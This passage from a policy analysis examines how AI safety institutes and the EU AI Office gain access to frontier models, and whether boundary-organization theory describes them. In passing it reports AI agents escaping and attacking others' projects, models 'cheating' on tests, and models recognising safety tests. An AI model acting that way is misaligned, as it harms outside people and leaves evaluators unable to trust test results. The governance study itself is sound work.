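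Scientists helped to write those questions. In June the Commission had appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, and they serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms and publicly declare their interests. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised the British Taskforce, is a member. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and self-improving AI, it contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

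The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also briefed member state representatives in November (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). The AI Office has its own lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The panel gives outside scientists a more visible part in official decisions than AISI's advisory board did. But the Commission appoints the panel's members and decides whether to renew their terms. The Commission also holds the companies' answers, so other scientists cannot yet tell whether the panel's questions produced anything useful.

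### What legal power solves, and what it leaves open

Legal power is most useful when a developer refuses to cooperate. The AI Office can fine a company that sells a model in the EU and will not explain how it tested the model, while a British tester facing the same refusal can only complain or wait for the next model.

The Act is less useful before release, when AISI does much of its most valuable work, because it exempts research and testing that developers carry out before putting a model on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that it does not cover the summer's incidents, a dispute first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione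 europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Each side can find support in the text of the Act. Article 2 contains the exemption, but Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A court may have to decide between these readings. Any country that copied the European law to test models early would need to add that right to its own version.

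The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos is another reason for caution. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, after months of negotiation over the terms and American restrictions on foreign users, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). AISI, which has no legal power, had tested the first Mythos in April and Mythos 5 before its release in June. Neither agency received Mythos 5.1.

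Anthropic had told Brussels that it needed Washington's permission, according to CNBC sources cited in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. ENISA had less trouble with OpenAI, which gave it GPT-6 Astra (Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*). The episode is an imperfect test of the AI Act because most of the negotiation took place before 2 August and ENISA does not have the AI Office's powers. Still, threatening to restrict a model's sale in Europe puts little pressure on a company that has not put it on sale there.

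A legal duty can't make a developer hand over information it doesn't have. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The Commission also needs people who can tell a good answer from an evasive one. AISI's testers have three years of practice at breaking safeguards. The panel's 60 members have impressive experience, but most have other jobs.

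Enforcement also changes how companies talk to officials. Mätzler described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mondaq now advises companies to review their answers thoroughly in-house before sending them. This caution is sensible when a mistake can bring a fine, but it makes puzzling results harder to investigate. A tester who wants an engineer's first guess about why a model behaved oddly may have to wait weeks for an answer approved by lawyers.

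Political pressure can still decide whether officials use their powers. Stan notes that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google, so a commissioner considering a fine for OpenAI would have to weigh what tariffs might cost European exporters. Officials also face pressure to follow the news. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover fundamental rights as well as hacking. The questions about escaped agents followed the headlines, though the requests about training data did not. Lazaro Cabrera now co-chairs the Act's Advisory Forum, so at least one critic has a formal way to object.

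On balance, the European system strengthens salience most, because the people who read an evaluation can restrict the model it describes. Its published procedures should also help legitimacy. Credibility could suffer if each side treats a test as evidence for a court case and chooses what to disclose on that basis.

### A British statute or a single regulator

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. A narrower bill could give AISI a right to test models without changing regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued since 2024 for legal powers of access.

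A right of access might require any developer selling a frontier model in Britain to give AISI the model a fixed number of weeks before release, along with a version without safeguards. Ministers would then get results while the developer could still act on them. The right would be most valuable for the models developers least want tested, because voluntary access works worst for those.

But Britain has limited power to enforce such a law against American companies. A developer could release its model in Britain late or not at all, leaving British hospitals and banks without it. If the White House told the company to keep a model from foreign testers, as it reportedly did in September, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments. It would probably obey the one that could block its sales everywhere. A British law would therefore protect AISI's access much better when a company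 is reluctant than when Washington objects.

The committee's single regulator would have a broader purpose and could take up complaints about discrimination and privacy, which would give people affected by those problems a reason to feel that the system serves them. It would be difficult to decide how closely to connect the regulator to the testers, since developers are open with AISI partly because it cannot punish them.

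Suppose AISI finds a simple trick that defeats a model's safeguards four days before the model's planned release. If AISI may tell only the developer, the regulator will know nothing about the fault. But if AISI must tell the regulator at once, the developer's engineers will be more guarded the next time AISI asks how the safeguards work. Parliament could require AISI to tell the regulator only about faults that the developer has not repaired by release, which would preserve some of the engineers' candour and still inform the regulator of the faults it most needs to know about.

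*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) reports that participants at an Oxford workshop discussed how institutes might coordinate with regulators and handle classified material. AISI's tests would be more salient if a regulator relied on them, but AISI would need its own director and budget to keep the regulator from influencing the results.

### A law for the American institute

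Congress has considered giving the American institute a statutory basis since at least 2024, when Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act to establish it within NIST. Congress did not pass the bill, and CAISI still depends on the Commerce Department for its duties and existence.

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for legislation, but perhaps not by enough. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. They need four more votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is possible for an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. It takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives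 would have to join them.

Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISSI into a bill that the President can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. A statute passed in the same way could set the institute's duties and require it to report to Congress, restoring some of the accountability it lost when its reports stopped. Steady funding would also help the institute keep scientists it now risks losing to developers.

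The Pentagon's weapons-testing office took its reports out of public view despite a legal duty to publish them, which is a reason not to expect too much from a statute. The content of a statute matters too. If Congress wrote into law the duties that CAISI received in June 2025, the institute would have a permanent legal obligation to defend American companies abroad. That might please American developers, but it would confirm the doubts of foreign developers whose models it tests. Wiblin also expects CAISI to become the home of American AI regulation. If it does, developers may lose the confidence they had in it as an agency that measured rather than enforced.

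Congress can get some information without the President's signature. Wiblin proposes hearings at which company staff would answer under oath about the models they are training and any safety test results too embarrassing to publish. Such hearings would produce evidence that AISI and CAISI cannot demand. But legislators would choose the questions, and a televised hearing is a bad place to establish why a safeguard failed.

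### Outside assessors for the classified tests

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy for Executive Order 14409 that the administration could adopt without Congress. Federally funded research centres would assess frontier models, and the agencies would still make the final decision. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the paper, bases the plan on FedRAMP, the federal programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before government agencies authorise them.

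A second group of experts would make the classified results more credible to people allowed to see them, but everyone else would have to trust two secret judgements instead of one. Liu thinks the extra burden is manageable, but even a few more days matter when the government has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it.

The paper's other proposal, to publish criteria for trusted partners, would do more for legitimacy. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so a small power company that didn't get early access could check whether it met the same standard as a large one. NIST could publish them even if the classified tests did not change.

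### A wider role for AISI

Another response to AISI's dependence on developers is to give it more work that doesn't require their permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose this in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), written after American pressure had put AISI's access in doubt. They want AISI to support the AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI products for buyers. AISI would maintain Inspect as a common tool and help set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met those requirements.

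They also want AISI to study problems that developers have neglected, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. That research would have helped the GitHub maintainers whom AISI's agents contacted in July. All of this work could continue if a developer withheld its next model, and much of it would be useful to hospitals and power companies, which buy AI products long after the first tests.

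The wider role would supplement early access well but would be a poor replacement for it, however, because AISI's expertise might become outdated if it went too long without the newest models. In 2026 its estimate of how fast hacking ability was improving became outdated within about two months. If its staff had to wait for public versions with the filters on, they would base their standards for assurance firms on older models than the ones attackers were already using. They would also lose the chance to get faults repaired before release.

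It would also give AISI an interest in the success of the British AI assurance industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, and they hope AISI's tools will give British firms an advantage. A French or American firm that failed certification could reasonably suspect that AISI had written the requirements to favour its British rivals, much as foreign readers were suspicious of CAISI's choice of tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's staff and do not want AISI to become a research funder, though it already funds research through its Alignment Project.

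### Publication duties and fixed terms

A legal duty to publish would make it harder for officials to quietly block an institute's reports. The law could require a short public record of each test, including an overall score, by a deadline such as 30 days after the model's release. Officials who wanted to withhold any of this for security reasons would have to explain why to a legislative committee. The record could also list models the institute requested but did not receive.

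A duty to publish scores would protect credibility, because other scientists could compare them with their own. But under voluntary access, it might encourage developers to hold back the models they expect to do badly. Companies confident about their safeguards would cooperate, and the public record would fill up with good results. A publication duty therefore works much better alongside a legal right of access. If Parliament or Congress passed only the duty, the institute could publish more about the models it tests but have access to fewer of them.

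Fixed terms for directors are meant to protect them from dismissal over an unwelcome finding. Collin Burns was removed from CAISI after four days, which shows how little security a director has now, although the reported reason was not a finding. How much a fixed term protects a director depends on the rules for removal. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but in August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer more than two years before hers ended, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

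Britain has a stronger model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. It has a legal duty to publish its forecasts, and the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons can veto the appointment or dismissal of its chair. A similar rule for AISI would let a director publish an awkward result about a company that ministers were courting. It might also make the director less useful to those ministers, because a Prime Minister who cannot choose or remove an adviser may turn to someone else. AISI's influence in 2026 owed a great deal to its closeness to Downing Street. A single long term would be safer than renewable ones like those of the EU's scientific panel, since a director hoping for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it.

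### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have offered an alternative that needs no law. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a developer could, in principle, watch training as it happens and see how much of the research the company's models do. AISI cannot see this, and it was the main gap in the evidence behind its letter to the Prime Minister.

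Private groups already test models from outside. They differ from public testers, and from one another, in who controls the money and the results.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's voluntary testing | The British government | AISI, after showing developers its results | The developer, by withholding its next model; ministers, through the budget |
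| AI Office evaluation | The EU | The Commission, within its confidentiality rules | The Commission; a developer that obstructs it risks a fine |
| Research centres, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes | The US Defense Department | The government, which keeps the tests classified | The Defense Department |
| Private testers, such as Apollo Research and METR | Donors or developers, depending on the group and the project | Depends on the agreement with the developer | The developer, for unreleased models |
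| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The developer, because the promise is voluntary |

How useful the embedded evaluators are to outsiders will depend on their contracts. If they can publish without the company's approval, they could be more credible than any government tester on how developers train models. If the company can dismiss them or edit their reports, they will be closer to consultants. Bank supervisors in the United States also station examiners inside large banks, but the examiners work for the supervisor and the bank cannot dismiss them.

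Private testers have shown that they can criticise the companies that give them access. In August, METR published its own report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo depended more on the developer, because it warned that its tests of GPT-6 Astra proved little in OpenAI's own system card. A tester with a contractual right to publish would not have needed to rely on the developer to publish such a warning.

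Law can increase demand for private testing without making the testers independent. Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. If the developer chooses and pays the tester, a firm that finds embarrassing faults may lose the next contract to a more lenient rival. The AI Office could reduce that risk by approving a list of testers and assigning one to each model, with developers paying into a common fund. Developers would object to opening their systems to people they had not chosen, and doing so would create a real security risk. But testers would no longer have to please the developer to get their next job.

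Even well-paid, independent evaluators would have a legitimacy problem if they answered only to their host company and their own board. Nobody elected them, and a parliamentary committee could not easily question them about what they chose to leave out. They could still supply evidence that a public institute lacks, but for AISI or the AI Office to use it, developers would have to let the evaluators share it without asking permission each time.

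## Whether the boundary-organization model fits the institutes

Legal access, fixed terms and embedded evaluators would each change whom a tester of AI models has to please. Guston's theory predicts that a body will remain stable if it answers separately to scientists and to politicians. No published author appears to have tested that prediction on AISI or CAISI, or applied his criteria to them.

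Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to applying Guston's model, describing AI safety institutes as an "institutional interface" or "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy. Araujo and colleagues also call the institutes a bridge, but between governments, industry and society, which gives developers a place they lack in Guston's model. Ziosi and colleagues describe the institutes by what they might do, such as evaluating models or developing standards. Two papers apply related concepts to other parts of AI governance. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) examines the psychological vocabulary used in AI governance, and *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) deals with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under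 official supervision. Applying Guston's model to the institutes is therefore an inference from the public record, as is applying the theories of resource dependence and regulatory intermediaries.

### Evidence for the fit

On its website, AISI calls itself a "research organisation in the heart of the UK government", and its formal structure meets most of Guston's criteria. Its conduct in 2026 is better evidence of whether it fits the model. In late September, while British ministers were trying to restore its access to American models, AISI published a comparison that made OpenAI's newest model look worse than an older one. In November, its directors told the Prime Minister that they were "highly uncertain" about the danger he wanted to warn the world about. A body that cared only about pleasing ministers would have had reasons to leave out both. Guston would expect this behaviour from staff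 who also needed scientists' respect, although honest staff might have done the same without that pressure.

AISI's reports have worked as boundary objects, but people can share a document without understanding each other. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* distinguishes genuine boundary objects, which groups use knowing that their readings differ, from "counterfeit" ones, where each group wrongly believes that the other reads a term as it does. AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes "cheated" could be either. AISI's definition of cheating covers breaking the rules of a test and does not mention intent. A minister who reads the definition can use the finding safely, but one who sees only a headline may think the models set out to deceive their testers.

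CAISI fitted the model until the summer of 2026. It published methods that scientists could criticise and results that a senator's office cited. After it stopped publishing, it was accountable to science mostly in name. That doesn't prove it was never a boundary organization. The Belfer Center report likens the logic of Guston's model to the position of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and had a reputation for political neutrality. A new Republican majority abolished the office in 1995, mainly to show fiscal discipline. If the kind of organization Guston favoured can be abolished that easily, dual accountability protects a body much better from everyday pressure than from a political principal who is willing to do without it.

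### Power without authority

In the Belfer Center report, principals on both sides rely on the boundary organization for resources. But AISI relies on the developers more than they rely on it. *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, gives the standard account of such relationships. Every organization needs things that others supply, and a supplier can influence it without having formal authority over it. The supplier has more influence when the resource is more important, when it has more discretion over who gets the resource, and when there are fewer other suppliers.

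Unreleased models score high on all of these. AISI cannot do pre-deployment evaluation without them, no British law stops a developer from refusing access, and only a handful of companies build them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses its discretion over access, because anyone with a copy can supply the model.

Pfeffer and Salancik also recognised that a party can control a resource it doesn't own by making rules for its owners. This describes the White House's position in September 2026 better than anything in Guston.

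AISI and the developers usually depend on each other. Developers learn about faults from AISI in time to repair them, and they can tell customers that a government tested the model. A developer has power over AISI to the extent that AISI would lose more than the developer if they stopped working together. That power shrinks when several developers have models of similar ability. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September, but it had GPT-6 Astra and could still tell ministers roughly what the best models could do.

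If depending on developers for access affects what the institutes write, they should be more candid about models they can get without permission. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 fits this, because it named the Chinese model and gave only averages for unnamed American ones. But CAISI, which helped write it, has a duty to represent American interests, which could explain the difference equally well. AISI's report on Astra does not fit well, because it named a supplier's models and published the unflattering rates.

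The Belfer Center report also distinguishes boundary organizations from "boundary-spanning" ones, which deal with outsiders to get resources or ward off threats. AISI's memoranda with developers are boundary-spanning in this sense. Guston's theory gives no reason to think seeking resources from a supplier would bring stability.

### Peers who work for the companies under test

Scientific accountability is a weaker check when many of the scientists best able to judge a test work for the companies whose models AISI is testing. Even those who work elsewhere often know one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks that relied heavily on trust and reputation, and a relatively small group with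 outsized influence on policy. They also saw a risk of monoculture, in which people fail to notice the assumptions they share. An AISI researcher, an outside reviewer and a developer's head of safety may all belong to this community, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers.

The overlap varies by subject. Many hacking experts work outside the AI companies, and some of them, from SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre, helped AISI with its Zero Energy range. Far fewer experts on recursive self-improvement work outside the companies, and AISI's directors made their boldest claims on that subject.

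Commercial rivalry provides some of the missing scrutiny. A scientist at OpenAI has good reason to look for mistakes in a report that is favorable to Anthropic. But rivalry is a poor check on errors that benefit the whole industry, because no developer gains by pointing out that a test is too easy on all of them.

### A government that wants two things

Principal-agent theory is simplest when the principal has one goal, but Britain and the United States each want both protection from AI and a strong AI industry. The United States had both goals before the Trump administration set CAISI's mandate. In CSIS's interview *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, described its mission as advancing the science and also spoke of "promoting safe AI innovation".

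In Guston's case, politicians wanted both research and commercial inventions from the National Institutes of Health. A patent could serve both purposes, since a scientist could use it to claim priority and a politician could count it as output. By contrast, a report that a domestic company's AI model helps people break into banks serves the government's interest in protection but works against its interest in the company's success.

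An institute with a divided principal might gain some freedom if one group of officials defends it when another objects, but its position might also depend on which group wins. The American record supports the second possibility. Officials disagreed about who should control testing, and the result was a silent CAISI and a new process in which it had no named role. In Britain the division has harmed AISI less so far, partly because Burnham wanted an international agreement and AISI's warning helped him argue for one. A finding that threatened a large American investment in Britain would strain the arrangement more.

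### Rost's grades for AISI

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges AISI by standards from political theory. He compares six ways of overseeing AI, from the rules on sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. He grades each on six dimensions as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Dimension | AISI's grade | Rost's main evidence |
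|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: public reasons that those affected could accept | Strained | Ministers created AISI without legislation, and its remit no longer covers bias and discrimination |
| Accountability: information, debate and consequences | Adequate | Published reports, Inspect, and scrutiny by Parliament |
| Corrigibility: power to correct or halt an AI system | Failing | AISI cannot compel disclosure, changes or delay |
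| Non-domination: whether affected people can contest decisions | Strained | Developers can stop cooperating, and AISI has no recourse |
| Subsidiarity: authority at the level where it works best | Adequate | The international network, and software that other countries can use |
| Institutional resilience: ability to withstand shocks | Strained | AISI has no statute, and nothing would replace it |

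Two of these grades are hard to reconcile with Rost's indicators. Accountability is adequate only if information, debate and consequences are all present. That grade is reasonable for AISI's accountability to Parliament and ministers, who can question its directors and cut its budget. But Rost defines accountability as the governed party's accountability, and his worked example about medical devices grades how manufacturers answer to the regulator. AISI cannot impose any consequence on a developer, so by that standard the grade should be strained at best, and probably failing.

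Rost's "failing" grade for AISI on corrigibility looks too harsh. He reserves "failing" for cases where no external mechanism exists to correct or halt a system, and uses "strained" where correction happens mainly through voluntary compliance. Developers have repeatedly repaired faults that AISI found, which is voluntary compliance. Rost also grades the developers' voluntary commitments as "strained" because the companies can correct their own systems. They can still do so when AISI tests them, so it is odd that adding an outside tester lowers the grade.

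The evidence for his other grades is mixed. Rost is right that the 2025 renaming narrowed AISI's remit. OECD (2026) says it broadened the remit to cover safety and security, but the original remit already included security. His claims about access rest largely on one TIME article from January 2025, and he does not discuss Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro two months later or the memoranda that followed. He describes the international network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal after the United States withdrew from joint testing, yet the two institutes published a joint assessment in July 2026. His grade of "strained" for resilience has held up well, since AISI changed departments and lost early access to a model within months of his paper.

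Rost devised the framework and assigned all the grades himself. He acknowledges both limitations, presents his conclusions as hypotheses and asks for independent raters. He lists three of his 36 grades as borderline, none of them AISI's.

Rost's most useful point for Guston's theory is that even full access to a model may not reveal how it will behave outside a test. Principal-agent theory treats hidden information as a problem that disclosure could fix. But a model, unlike an aquifer, may change because it is being measured, and Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with almost 80% accuracy. AISI's work on Astra partly supports him, because reading the model's written reasoning revealed its suspicions about the test but could not remove them.

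### Rival descriptions

A measurement laboratory chooses tests on technical grounds, publishes whatever it finds and leaves the consequences to others. This describes the institutes' testers better than the institutes as a whole. Much of the institutes' daily work fits the description, including CAISI's finding that a Chinese model was often cheaper than an American one. But a measurement laboratory has no reason to lobby against foreign regulation, as CAISI's mandate requires, or to write to a Prime Minister about systems that don't exist yet.

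Neither institute has gained any power to compel developers, as a regulator in waiting should over time. Developers should also cooperate with a regulator in waiting because they expect it to gain such power. The threat of law may have helped at the start, but it cannot be the main reason for cooperation since then. Araujo and colleagues thought in 2024 that the threat of stronger enforcement had probably helped the institutes negotiate access. If so, cooperation should have weakened as the threat faded. In early 2025 the British government backed away from regulation, and within weeks Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving AISI early access. But that December Google promised AISI priority access, although Parliament had still passed no AI bill.

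The idea of a regulatory intermediary fits the institutes better because it has a place for the companies. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party between regulator and target. This intermediary may supply expertise, monitor the target or build trust, as an accountant does when auditing a bank for its supervisor. Britain has no regulator for frontier models, but the regulator in this theory need not be a state agency (*About this issue*, The ANNALS, 2017). A developer that writes its own safety rules could count as both regulator and target, with AISI checking whether its safeguards work. However, AISI often measures what a model can do without reference to anyone's rules, and an intermediary has no particular need to satisfy scientists.

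The theory is still useful for thinking about access. *Enriching the RIT framework*, by Abbott and colleagues, stresses how much depends on who selects the intermediary, and how. Ministers set up AISI, but each developer decides whether AISI will test its next model, so in effect the target helps select its own examiner.

A captured agency would protect the companies it tests. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model, which is hard to reconcile with outright capture. CAISI's duty to defend American companies abroad looks more like capture, but politicians imposed that duty. They also halted CAISI's reports while OpenAI was asking for it to have more responsibility, so the industry didn't get what it asked for. A subtler form of capture remains possible. Araujo and colleagues mention the concern that voluntary testing may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. AISI could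 then serve the industry's interests without softening its reports, by reassuring ministers that someone was already dealing with the problem. Britain's lack of a frontier AI law is consistent with this, but ministers' hopes for economic growth could explain it just as well.

The last candidate is a security service's technical arm, which would study threats to the state, keep its results secret and be seen by foreign governments as part of an intelligence system. Both countries have moved in this direction since 2025. AISI's remit has narrowed to security, and American officials have put the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models need special treatment, though that decision bypassed CAISI rather than turning it into a security body. AISI also still publishes in *Science* and gives away its testing software. When its agents attacked real people's projects, it disclosed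 this within a week, which a secret service would probably have kept secret. The description therefore fits AISI's recent direction and some of its customers, but not its public work.

### A model with three sides

Other scholars have extended Guston's model. In *Hybrid Management* (2001), Miller argued that boundary-organization theory needed refocusing for international politics, where settings are more complex and contested, and used the UN climate convention's scientific advisory body as his case. In *On Being All Things to All People* (2012), Parker and Crona studied a university research centre in Arizona that worked with local water managers. The centre had to satisfy groups with conflicting demands and unequal power, and its staff had to keep managing the tensions because they could not resolve them permanently. In *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (2010), Clark, Tomich and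 colleagues drew on agricultural and forestry research and called for different kinds of support for different forms of boundary work.

A version of the model for AI institutes would add developers as a third side, alongside politicians and scientists. The institute needs something from each side, and each can withdraw it. Politicians provide authority and money, scientists give its results credibility, and developers provide unreleased models. The institute is secure only while no side can withdraw its contribution without much loss to itself. The sides need not be equal, and outsiders such as the White House matter when they can put pressure on one of them.

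| Episode | With two sides | With three sides |
|---|---|---|
| AISI goes without Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Unexpected, because ministers and scientists still supported AISI | Expected once the developer, or a government with power over it, preferred to withhold the model |
| CAISI stops publishing, 2026 | Explained: scientists had no sanction that officials feared | Adds little, because OpenAI supported CAISI |
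| The institutes test open-weight models without asking | No reason to treat them differently from closed models | Expected, because the developer has given up its control |
| AISI publishes an unflattering comparison of OpenAI's models | Explained by AISI's need for scientific credibility | Explained only if OpenAI also needed AISI, or didn't mind much |

Adding developers as a third side therefore helps most in explaining access, while the older two-sided model is enough to explain the American publication halt. But the three-sided model can explain any outcome after the fact. Its users can attribute a softened report to AISI's dependence on the developer, and an unsoftened one to the developer's dependence on AISI. They should have to estimate how much each depends on the other before the report appears, for instance from how many comparable AI models AISI has access to and how soon the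 developer plans its next release.

Its central claim also lacks a confirmed example. Developers have withheld models, but there is no public case of one doing so to punish AISI for a critical report. Nobody has reported such a motive for Google's decision in 2025 or Anthropic's in 2026. The threat of losing access may deter testers even if no developer ever carries it out, but it may also be weaker than it looks.

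Comparing AISI's reports with those of the EU's AI Office could test whether depending on developers' permission softens AISI's findings, as the three-sided model suggests. The AI Office can fine a developer that obstructs an evaluation, so it has much less reason than AISI to worry about losing access. If both publish reports on the same closed models, and AISI's are just as blunt over several years, then the model is wrong about this effect.
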